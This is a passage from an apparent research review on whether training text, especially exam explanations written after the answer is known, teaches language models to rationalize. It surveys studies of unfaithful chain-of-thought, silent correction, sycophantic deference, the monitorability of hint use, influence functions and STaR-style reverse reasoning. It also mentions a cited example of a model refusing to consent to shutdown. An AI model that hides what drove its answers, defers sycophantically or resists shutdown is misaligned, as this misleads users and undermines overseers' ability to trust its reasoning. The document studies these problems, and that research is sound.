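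A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model rationalizes. Taken literally, the scoring formula counts it as a failure when a model points out the inserted mistake and returns to its original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Han and colleagues report that most failures came from inconsistency instead, often because a model corrected the mistake silently. Silent correction hides something from the reader, but it's different from inventing reasons for an answer. The fully trained MiMo scored only 7.12% on mathematics, where a capable model can most easily detect a wrong argument.

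Mayne and colleagues found the opposite trend in Olmo 3. They asked models to explain decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then tested whether the explanation helped an observer, also a language model, predict the decision for a similar patient. Their score is

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If an observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. The score stayed flat or fell between the end of pretraining and the final base model, then generally rose through post-training. During post-training, it fell only when the developers fine-tuned the non-reasoning version on ordinary instructions. The 32B reasoning model reached its highest score, 34.3%, at the end of post-training.

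Much of this improvement could come from better explanations in general rather than better reports of what the model did. In the same study, Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and about 90% of the benefit remained. A model that always rationalized the same way could also score well, because its stated reasons would still help predict its answers.

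In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) used a task where every correct step is known. Four boxes contain the letters A, B, C and D, and the model has to track them through up to 24 swaps, writing out the contents of all the boxes after each swap. Xin changed one of the written states to a wrong but possible arrangement and checked whether the model continued from it. The next table shows how often Qwen3 models continued from the wrong state on problems where their own earlier steps had been correct.

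| Parameters | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 58.3% | 86.1% |
| 4 billion | 93.4% | 91.2% |
| 8 billion | 93.4% | 94.1% |
| 14 billion | 97.3% | 99.6% |

Post-training made almost no difference in models with 4 billion or more parameters. The large gap at 1.7 billion probably reflects a difference in ability, since the base model's steps were correct up to the edit only 53% of the time, compared with 93% for the tuned version. When they had to answer without writing steps, the models capable of the task did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps.

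These models can't have known the answer in advance, so the task leaves little room for post hoc rationalization. Still, the larger base models used the written reasoning even when it was wrong, which rules out the idea that pretraining teaches models to ignore all such reasoning. The results may not apply to longer, freer reasoning, because Xin included three worked examples in the required format and turned off the tuned models' thinking mode.

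These studies could all be right despite their conflicting results. Suppose that post-training made a model better at catching mistakes and changed nothing else. The model would make fewer inconsistent errors on reversed questions, so it would look more faithful in Arcuschin and colleagues' test. It would also overrule more of the arguments that Han and colleagues inserted, so it would look less faithful in theirs. It might look the same on the box task, because even the best models hardly ever returned to the correct sequence after an edit. All three results could therefore occur without any change in how often the model rationalizes.

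### Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers have tracked in more detail how training affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or give way to them even when they are wrong. Sycophancy is the closest parallel to rationalizing because a user's opinion is one of the cues that models follow but don't mention in their reasoning.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of open models. It gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", then measured the probability of each answer letter.

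They measured how far the sentence shifted those probabilities, because counting changed answers can be misleading. Suppose one model gives the correct answer 20 times the probability of B, and another gives it only 3 times the probability. If the sentence makes B five times as likely relative to the correct answer in both models, the first still favors the correct answer by 4 to 1, while the second now favors B by 5 to 3. Only the second model's answer changed, but the sentence influenced both equally. Post-training made models much more confident in their answers, so they could appear more independent even if the user's opinion influenced them just as much.

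Every base model's answers shifted toward claims in the prompt. A professor's statement generally had more effect than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons of this kind on four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 cases, the same statement had the stronger effect on both the base model and its released descendant. Mentioning an option, even without endorsing it, produced a good part of the effect.

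Backing down when challenged had a different origin. When the researchers replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the three base models they could test mostly kept their answers. The released models gave up more than half of their low-confidence correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones.

Exam pages look more like the first situation, in which a claim about the answer comes before the model responds. If they teach any part of sycophancy, it is therefore most plausibly deference to such claims. But models could also learn this deference from any text in which a statement helps predict what comes next. Yao and colleagues looked only at the answer letter, so they didn't test whether base models invent reasons for the answers they defer to.

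*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers inserted a wrong answer in the form "The answer is (w)", which happens to resemble an answer key, and studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The heads that carry the stated answer were already active in the base model. In the tuned model, the ten strongest had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, while the heads that retrieve the model's own answer had hardly changed. Choosing the ten by their strength in the tuned model probably exaggerates the difference, but the fitted slope for all the heads that carry the stated answer was also above one, at 1.33.

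Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at each stage with three benchmarks. One tests whether a model gives up a correct answer when a user disputes it, another tests whether it agrees with a user's stated opinion, and the third tests whether it validates the user too readily when giving personal advice.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
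| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Validates the user | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

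The base models already agreed with the user's opinion about 72% of the time, with only two positions to choose from. Fine-tuning raised this further and had an even larger effect on validation. Fine-tuning also made models less likely to give up correct answers, which seems to contradict the finding by Yao and colleagues that base models mostly stand firm. But Yao and colleagues used a bare objection, while the users in this benchmark also offered justifications and citations. A base model may keep its answer when a user merely doubts it but give it up when the user offers text that looks like evidence.

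In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They showed each model a moral scenario, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy, and wrote the model's initial verdict for it. A user then disagreed or made a neutral remark. They measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

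In Olmo 3 7B, this difference jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the developers introduced instruction data. That mix also contains the synthetic questions and answers described earlier, some of which may be answer-conditioned. But many kinds of data changed at once, and the model deferred about as often as before to opinions stated before it had given any verdict. K2-Horizon 3.7B gave way from the earliest checkpoint tested, while Apertus 8B rarely did so until fine-tuning, even though its pretraining data included instruction-style text. Instruction data may therefore contribute, but they don't always have this effect.

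Huang and Cai also examined which scenarios made each model give way, and found that base models predicted this poorly. For Tülu 3 8B, the checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while a model that different developers had trained from the same base removed 19%. If rationalizing works similarly, a search for question types where exam pages have influenced a model would work better on base models, because post-training may have hidden the pattern by the time a model is released.

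### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Comparing stages of one model can't show how much depends on the particular pretrained model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) addressed this by fine-tuning two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and Flan, a collection of language tasks. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which gave 12 models.

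They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, one prompt asked what share of a resource to allocate, while another first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. A model showed the bias if its answer was higher with the second prompt. If biases came from the fine-tuning data, models fine-tuned on Flan should have similar bias profiles, whichever pretrained model they started from.

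The profiles grouped more closely by pretrained model than by fine-tuning data. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model and 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data. Grouping by pretrained model also scored higher for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

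Even 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlapped heavily. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the pretraining text. Itzhak and colleagues also kept the fine-tuning relatively light, training a limited set of added weights and cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. More extensive fine-tuning might have had a larger effect.

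This result and Huang and Cai's could both be correct, although they seem to conflict. Itzhak and colleagues compared different pretrained models and found that their broad tendencies differ. Huang and Cai compared models with the same pretraining and found that post-training largely determines which particular questions cause trouble.

Nobody has yet run this kind of crossed experiment on rationalizing. To test the effect of exam pages, the experiment would have to use pretrained models that differ only in their training text. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different corpora but judged it too expensive.

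### Rewards, preferences and easy questions

Han and colleagues think that reinforcement learning lowered their scores because it usually rewards only a correct final answer in the right format. To check, they graded the outputs of four DeepSeek models using a reward for writing out steps, taken from an open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1. Outputs in which the reasoning and answer disagreed earned 0.67 on average, slightly more than the 0.63 for consistent ones. Such a reward doesn't discourage inconsistency, though developers may have used different rewards. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) also reports that motivated reasoning can emerge during reinforcement learning that doesn't directly reward or penalize the reasoning text.

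But MiMo's score hardly changed when reinforcement learning came straight after pretraining. If answer-only rewards were enough to cause the drop, it should have appeared there too. Perhaps the rewards lower the score more once fine-tuning has taught a model to write long reasoning that its answer need not depend on.

Reinforcement learning can also make it easier to tell from a model's reasoning what influenced its answer. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models with rewards for accuracy and format only. They gave the models hints and had another language model judge from the reasoning whether the hints had influenced the answers. To calculate the score, they multiplied the share of influenced answers it caught by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly cleared, so rates of 80% and 75% would give 0.60.

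During the first 300 training steps, the best scores were 0.06 to 0.17 higher than at the start, depending on the training data. These figures somewhat overstate the early improvement because they compare the best checkpoint with the starting point. Training on instruction-following tasks helped most. Later gains were smaller, and training on mathematics alone led to a slight loss. The researchers attribute the gains to less varied outputs and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depended more on the reasoning. A model that attends more to the prompt may simply be more likely to mention a hint.

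Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, argue that reinforcement learning makes models' answers depend more on their reasoning. They deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. On a set of school mathematics problems, it changed 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and over 90% of the time for two DeepSeek-R1 models, but only 5% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6. These results may be compatible with the seemingly contradictory findings of Han and colleagues, who inserted false arguments instead of deleting needed steps. A model might depend on its own steps and still reject a false argument.

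The comparison is also weak evidence about training. It uses models from different companies rather than stages of the same model, and Basu and Chakraborty classified Grok-4's reasoning mode as not trained this way partly because of how it behaved. The DeepSeek models appear to be smaller models fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. If so, their results can't show what reinforcement learning does directly.

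Preference training is a less convincing explanation for why models follow cues than is often assumed. Yang and colleagues found that it increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and Olmo followed hints less often after DPO. Preference training may have more effect on whether a model acknowledges following hints, since Olmo became less likely to do so at the same stage. However, according to Mayne and colleagues, Olmo's preference training also included steps to shorten its outputs, which could have removed mentions of hints without teaching the model to rationalize.

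Some questions may be too easy to need written reasoning. This would affect base and tuned models alike, and it fits the contrast between the box task and ordinary benchmarks. When Basu and Chakraborty had GPT-5.4 judge whether short film reviews were positive or negative, deleting a sentence of its reasoning changed the answer only 0.1% of the time. One review said only "very, very slow", which doesn't need five steps of analysis to classify.

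Their test can also make useful reasoning look unnecessary. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems without reasoning and 96% with it, yet deleting a single sentence of that reasoning changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. The other sentences probably contained enough information to recover the answer.

Easy questions let a model settle on an answer early, but they don't explain why it would hide the influence of a hint. Xiong and colleagues found that hints were harder to detect in the reasoning on difficult tasks. If easy questions were the main cause of concealment, hints should have been harder to detect on easy tasks.

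## Can data attribution trace rationalizing back to particular pages?

Data attribution probably can't trace rationalizing to particular pages, but it might show whether exam explanations contribute more to rationalizing than similar text does. Attribution methods estimate which training documents made a given output more or less likely. Nobody seems to have published an attribution study of rationalizing. The closest studies look at how models solve simple maths problems. Practice pages are among the influential documents in those studies, apparently because they show how to do the calculation.

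### What if a document had counted for more?

Retraining the model without a page and comparing the two versions would measure that page's effect, but doing this page by page takes far too much computation. An influence function estimates the result using only the trained model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues adapted the technique to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

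Training looks for the parameters θ, the model's internal numbers, that give the lowest average loss over N documents. The loss L(d, θ) on a document d is high when the model gives its words a low probability. If document d gets a little extra weight, ε, training has to minimize

J(θ) + ε L(d, θ)

where J is the average loss. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter. At the lowest point of J, every slope is zero. After the extra weight arrives, the parameters have to move by some small amount Δ until the slopes of the whole expression are zero again. Moving by Δ changes ∇J by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a table of how much each slope changes as each parameter moves. Therefore

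HΔ + ε ∇L(d, θ) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ).

It remains to work out how this move affects something of interest, f(θ), such as the log-probability of a particular response. The influence of d on f, per unit of extra weight, is

I(d) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ).

Adding one more copy of document d to the corpus corresponds to ε = 1/N. A document has high influence if changes to the model's weights that make the document more probable also make the response more probable, after accounting for how much those changes worsen the model's fit to the rest of the corpus.

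A toy example is a model with one parameter, x, which measures how strongly the model tends to defend a suggested answer rather than question it. The measurement f is equal to x. The model is trained on two documents. A forum post that questions a suggested answer has a loss of (x + 1)², and a prep page that defends its answer key has a loss of (x − 3)². The average loss is lowest at x = 1, halfway between −1 and 3, the values that minimize the two losses separately.

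| | Forum post | Prep page |
|---|---|---|
| Value of x that suits the document best | −1 | 3 |
| Slope of its loss at x = 1 | 4 | −4 |
| Curvature of the average loss (H) | 2 | 2 |
| Influence on x | −2 | 2 |

Each document starts with a weight of one half, so giving the prep page 10% more weight means ε = 0.05. The formula predicts that x will rise by 0.05 × 2, or 0.1, and the exact rise is 0.095. If the prep page's weight doubles, the formula predicts a rise of 1, but the exact rise is 0.67. The estimate is good for small changes in weight, and reweighting one page in a real corpus is a very small change.

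The Hessian rescales every score equally when there is only one parameter, but it can change the ranking when there are more. Suppose one page has a slope of −4 in a direction where the curvature is 8, and another has a slope of −2 in a direction where the curvature is 1. If f rises equally fast in both directions, their influences are 0.5 and 2. The second page has more influence despite its smaller slope because the loss on the other documents curves much less in that direction.

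### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For the smallest model that Grosse and colleagues tested, with 810 million parameters, this would be about 656 quadrillion entries, and the formula uses the Hessian's inverse. They used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming signals are statistically independent of the error signals that training sends back. This lets it reconstruct the layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables, one for each kind of signal. It then corrects this estimate by measuring the curvature along the directions given by these tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that part of the Hessian would have a trillion entries, while EK-FAC needs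 about 3 million numbers.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers of large models usually stop before then. Grosse and colleagues replaced the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and added a small constant to keep the calculation stable. This slightly changes the score's meaning. It now estimates how the finished model would change if it were nudged towards a document and penalized for moving far from its current state. On the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC estimated this about as accurately as a much slower standard method. Grosse and colleagues did not compare their scores with retraining from scratch.

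Computing a gradient for every training document would still take as much compute as pretraining. The researchers therefore scanned samples of at least 10 million sequences and processed dozens of responses in one pass.

### Thinly spread influence

If one page were responsible for a response, its influence score should stand out. Grosse and colleagues found no response that a single sequence dominated. A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence would multiply the response's probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence reached 1 for the eight responses whose scores they plotted. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences supplied between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the response. Attribution is therefore better at showing which kinds of text matter than at tracing a response to one page.

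Data attribution can sometimes link a model's behaviour to training text that shares few words with it. In one response, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential training sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely ship's computer, Hal, pleads with its human crew to stay. Another influential sequence described a man close to death in a desert. For the smallest model, the top sequences shared little with the response except words such as "continue" and "existing". The larger model's results are encouraging for research on rationalizing, which is also an abstract pattern, but the smallest model's suggest that studying small models may be misleading.

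The order of phrases in a text also strongly affected its influence. Grosse and colleagues invented the fact that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much various sentences would help a model complete it. Sentences that mentioned the office before the name had a large influence. When the name came first, the influence was much lower, and deleting the office made no further difference, so the model had apparently learned nothing from the connection between the two.

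Influence scores depend on word order, so the layout of an exam page should matter. When a user suggests an answer in the prompt, the answer comes before the model's reasoning, as it does on a page that prints the key before the explanation. Such pages should influence the model's response more than pages that put the explanation first. For an ordinary prompt, where the model reasons before it answers, the pages that explain first should have more influence. Grosse and colleagues caution that full training might generalize across word order in ways that influence functions miss.

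### Which pages influence simple maths?

The most relevant study of reasoning is by Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used EK-FAC on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each from the models' pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens in total. Each model answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations.

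Ruis and colleagues had 5 million influence scores for each question, so they could check whether documents that helped with one question also helped with another. The scores were mostly uncorrelated between different factual questions, but often correlated between questions that required the same procedure with different numbers. The correlation between slope questions averaged 0.32 for the 7B model and reached 0.96 for some pairs with the 35B model.

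Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn procedures from documents and apply them to new numbers. Formatting accounts for part of the similarity, though. Two slope solutions that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.55 for a pair with the same answer but different line breaks. For linear equations, only 34 of 190 pairs had a correlation above the highest found between an equation and an unrelated question. Ruis and colleagues concluded that superficial features mainly explained the results for that task.

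They also searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. For factual questions, they found the answer in 55% of cases for the 7B model and 30% for the 35B model, compared with 7.4% and zero for reasoning questions. The 7.4% doesn't match their description of finding two answers for the 7B model, which would be 5% of 40 questions, but the contrast is large either way. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents outside the top 500 that contained the result of at least one step, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

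Documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. This is evidence against one way exam pages might matter for maths, in which the model recalls a memorized answer and writes a derivation to match. The models seem to have relied on general methods, at least on these easy problems.

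The sources of the documents suggest something similar. Stack Exchange, whose users usually answer without a key, was about ten times as common near the top of the rankings for reasoning questions as in the training data. In the top 50 documents, it was 50 times as common for the 7B model and 62 times for the 35B model. But it was also heavily over-represented at the bottom of the rankings, among documents that made the solutions less probable, so these figures don't show that its pages help on balance. The "Math & Trivia" category was over-represented more than 20 times in the top 50 for both models. It may contain more exam-style text, but Ruis and colleagues don't say how much.

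### The page with the answer "(C)"

One of the influential documents that Ruis and colleagues print could have come from a prep site. It is a multiple-choice question on the slope of a line that passes through points P and Q and makes an angle θ with the x-axis. Option (C) is the correct formula, the difference in y divided by the difference in x. The other options are a version with plus signs, the angle itself, and its sine. Below the options is the text "Solution: Correct answer: (C)".

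The page has no explanation for a model to imitate, so its influence isn't good evidence that exam pages shape models' reasoning. It was most likely influential because the correct option spells out the formula that the model needs. The page is also only an illustration, one of 13 documents with slope equations that Ruis and colleagues found in the top 100s. They would have had to score the same page without its last line to learn whether the answer key mattered.

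A page of worked solutions on the order of operations is closer to an exam explanation. It works through each problem in short steps labelled "Parenthesis", "Multiply" or "Add", and ends each solution with a line such as "Answer: 30". It was among the ten most influential documents for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. This supports the weak version of the claim, that models learn how to write out solutions partly from practice pages. But it is little evidence for the strong version, because someone without the answer key would have written the same steps.

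The study's control prompts come closer to rationalizing. Ruis and colleagues wrote them to look like reasoning problems but already contain the answer. In one, they state that a line's slope is −22, ask what the slope is and tell the model to think step by step. The 7B model restated the slope, explained that finding it requires dividing the change in y by the change in x, and answered −22 without doing the division.

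The influence scores for this response had an average correlation of 0.05 with those for real slope questions, so writing about a method apparently draws on different documents than using it does. Across all the control questions, the scores for different responses also hardly correlated, averaging 0.06 for the 7B model and 0.10 for the 35B model. If the models relied on a general skill of elaborating on a given answer, the correlations should have been higher. But most of these questions, such as how many children are on a bus that has 21, needed no argument, so the result is weak evidence about prompts where a model has to defend a wrong answer.

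### What these rankings leave out

The study can't settle whether exam pages cause rationalizing, and Ruis and colleagues didn't design it to. It covers only simple mathematics, where a sound derivation is always available. They also chose tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time, but rationalizing matters most when a model is uncertain or misled by something in the prompt.

The scores also measure how a document affects the likelihood of a text, not whether the text is faithful. In one solution, the 7B model had to find the slope between (93, 28) and (74, 47). It correctly divided 19 by −19, then wrote that it would multiply the ratio by −1 to reverse the direction of the line. That would have given 1, but it wrote −1, which is the right answer. The extra step looks like a justification that played no part in the result. An influence score for the whole response combines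 this step with the sound ones, so it would not distinguish a document that encouraged the extra step from one that taught division.

The sample is also small. If exam explanations make up about 0.01% of the training data, 2.5 billion tokens would contain about 1,250 of them at 200 tokens each. If each were in a separate document, about one in eight of the top-500 lists would contain one by chance. Even if exam explanations were ten times as common in those lists as in the sample, a typical list would contain only one. Researchers would have to combine results from many questions or deliberately add exam pages to the sample.

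Ruis and colleagues raise a related objection to their own conclusion. The models might rely on rare documents that the sample missed, which would make the influential documents in the sample relatively unimportant. The researchers consider this unlikely because the top documents were so relevant. However, the most influential document for the 35B model on one slope question was a page about a lunar eclipse in 1946, which shows that the rankings contain noise.

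They also left out the fine-tuning data, although the responses came from fine-tuned models. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to that stage and reports that exploratory passages in long chains of thought consistently improved performance in maths and coding. If so, developers shouldn't want models to copy the direct style of exam explanations, though this finding again concerns performance rather than faithfulness.

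A result for one model may not apply to another. The average correlation between the two models' influence scores for the same prompts was 0.02. Even when both models gave exactly the same answer about the capital of Belgium, the correlation was only 0.19.

### Do the scores predict what retraining does?

Several groups have checked influence scores by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. Ruis and colleagues did this with fine-tuning data, using a 7B model and 10,000 questions from RACE, a reading dataset built from exams. Removing 2,000 random questions left accuracy at 82%, while removing the 2,000 most influential ones reduced it to 74%. On DROP, another reading dataset, accuracy was 57% and 38%, respectively. They measured accuracy on the same 50 questions they had used to compute the influence scores, which probably made the method look somewhat better than it would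 on new questions.

*DATE-LM* (2025) tests attribution methods on planted errors, such as training examples that give an Italian cheese a Canadian origin. Removing the top ten examples for each item and retraining made the model repeat the errors less often, and attribution methods did better than simpler baselines. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), the researchers retrained models from scratch without the documents their method had selected. This made the models worse than removing documents chosen by a keyword search or by two competing methods did.

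Other results are less favourable. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), keyword search outperforms gradient-based attribution on some benchmarks and does worse on others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influential documents contain what a model learned from them. They trained one model on a dataset and another on the same dataset without any of the sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact. If only the first model learned the property, they checked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences. On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they didn't always have the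 property.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of indirect influence in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They trained small models on Wikipedia and ranked the sentences by how much they strengthened the models' preference for correct grammar. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest and retrained. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The effects were also specific to each phenomenon. Removing its own set of sentences lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another phenomenon's set.

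For 14 of the 15 phenomena, less than a fifth of the top 60,000 sentences contained the phenomenon. Where Dai and colleagues could make the comparison, removing the influential sentences that didn't contain it had more effect than removing a random 60,000 that did. Similarly, text that looks nothing like an answer justification might do more to teach rationalizing than exam pages do. Researchers should therefore compare exam pages as a group with other groups of pages, as well as looking for exam pages at the top of a ranking.

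These experiments used models with about 67 million parameters, and each removal cut about 2.5% of the corpus. That share is around 250 times the middle estimate for exam explanations, so removing the explanations might have a much smaller effect.

### Aiming attribution at rationalizing

Attribution needs a numerical target that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so a yes-or-no judgement such as "the model rationalized" can't be used directly. The log-probability of a rationalizing response can, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Kowal and colleagues (2026) showing that attribution with this kind of target tends to find documents about general concepts in the query instead of the trait of interest. In the Kenta Maeda example, it would probably find pages about baseball.

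A better target compares two texts. Let J be a justification of the wrong answer that the user suggested, and let S be sound reasoning about the same question. The target is then

f(θ) = log P(J | question with suggestion) − log P(S | question with suggestion).

A document's score on this target is its influence on J minus its influence on S. A page about baseball should raise the probability of both texts, so most of its effect should cancel out. A page that teaches models to defend stated answers should raise the probability of J more than that of S. Dai et al. and Sindlinger et al. both used this kind of difference for pairs of correct and incorrect sentences.

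Some documents could still score highly for the wrong reason, for example because they contain the false claim that J relies on. To correct for this, researchers could subtract the same difference for the question without the suggestion. These log-probabilities for the Maeda question are invented:

| | With the suggestion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| J: he plays for a National League team, so implausible | −40 | −47 |
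| S: he is a pitcher and the series exists, so plausible | −42 | −41 |
| Difference (J − S) | 2 | −6 |

The suggestion moves the model's preference 8 units towards the justification. A document that strengthens the model's response to suggestions affects this number, but one that makes J more probable with or without a suggestion doesn't. J and S should also be similar in length and style, or the target will partly measure a preference for short or formal text.

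Neither version of the target measures concealment, which is part of this report's definition of rationalizing. To measure it, researchers could compare J with a version that also admits following the user's suggestion. Exam explanations might score high on the first target but not on this one, since they print their answer key openly.

Computing all of this on a base model would be best, because it avoids Ruis and colleagues' assumption that fine-tuning can be ignored in the calculation. It is also feasible, because Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested deferred to claims in the prompt.

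Researchers wouldn't have to find many exam pages in the training data, because they can compute influence scores for text the model has never seen, as Grosse and colleagues did with the president of Astrobia. They could collect exam explanations and compare them with pages on the same subjects:

| Compare exam explanations with | A higher score for exam explanations would suggest that |
|---|---|
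| Forum answers by people without the key | Knowing the answer in advance matters |
| The same questions and keys with no explanation | The explanations matter, not just the question format |
| Opinion pieces of similar length | Exam pages teach justification better than ordinary argument does |
| The same pages with the key moved to the end | Printing the answer first matters |

The comparison with forum answers is the most important, because it comes closest to isolating the effect of knowing the answer before writing the explanation. Comparing the ranks of pages would be safer than comparing their average scores, because a few extreme pages could determine the average. Grosse and colleagues found that the highest scores followed a power law, with infinite variance for some responses.

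Even if exam pages clearly had more influence per page than opinion writing, that wouldn't make them the main source of rationalizing. The influence of a group of pages is roughly the sum of each page's influence, and opinion writing is probably far more common in the data.

Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. calculated influence only through the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and treated the attention layers as fixed. In the Llama model discussed earlier, attention heads carried the suggested answer through the network. If exam pages mainly strengthen those heads, this method could miss the pages' effect completely.

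Tracing a model's internals, instead of its outputs, to training data might help with part of this problem. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does this for internal components and checks the results by intervening on the data. Researchers could similarly use the probes that Cox and colleagues developed to measure how strongly a model's internal state favours an answer before it starts to reason, then look for the pages that increase that preference. This would test whether exam pages teach early commitment, separately from whether they teach models to write persuasive justifications. In either case, a positive result would only show how sensitive the finished model is to more of this text, so researchers would still need to confirm it with models trained without the pages.

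## What happens when models are trained on explanations generated from the answer?

Training a model on explanations generated from the answer sometimes makes it more accurate and sometimes less. It is unclear whether this training makes the model's reasoning less faithful on ordinary questions, because the main studies either measured only accuracy or left the answer in the prompt. The practice is called reverse chain-of-thought generation. A model writes reasoning towards an answer it can see, and developers use the text for training. This is the closest parallel to training on exam explanations, although models write the explanations and the training comes after pretraining.

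### Explaining the questions a model got wrong

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this practice to improve the reasoning of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The model first answered each training question with written reasoning, following a few examples. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they marked the correct option and asked it to try again, a step they called rationalization. If the new reasoning ended in the marked option, they kept it too, but removed the mark from the question. They then trained the original model on everything they had kept, and repeated the process with the improved model.

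Removing the mark hides that the explanation was written to justify an answer already given. In the STaR data, unlike on a prep page, the reasoning comes straight after the question, as if the model had worked it out unaided. C4's cleaning rules could hide this on prep pages too, because they can delete the answer key but keep the explanation.

Zelikman and colleagues ran the process with and without this step on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

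| Test | Accuracy without rationalization | Accuracy with rationalization | Training questions explained from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 72.5% | 8.5% |
| GSM8K | 10.1% | 10.7% | 0.5% |

Rationalization helped on CommonsenseQA, although the final model was trained on only about 830 rationalized explanations. The gain on GSM8K was tiny, and the model trained with rationalization also had ten more rounds of training. On addition problems, rationalization mainly sped up learning. After one round, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from less than 1% to 32%, and the model learned to add numbers of several lengths at once instead of one length at a time.

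Many of the explanations were poor. The paper includes ten, picked at random, that the model wrote before any fine-tuning. One question asks where a town's courthouse is likely to be, and the marked option is "center of town". The model wrote that the capital city is the location of the capital of a state, and concluded that the answer was the center of town. Three of the ten give no reason at all. Later explanations may have been better, but it seems an explanation can be useful as training data without being a good argument.

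In some experiments, the researchers left the mark on the correct answer in part of the training data so that the model wouldn't forget how to use it. The model apparently learned that the marked option was always right. One question asked where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then answered "train station", which was the official answer. It had learned to copy the marked answer without learning to argue for it, so these seem to be separate habits.

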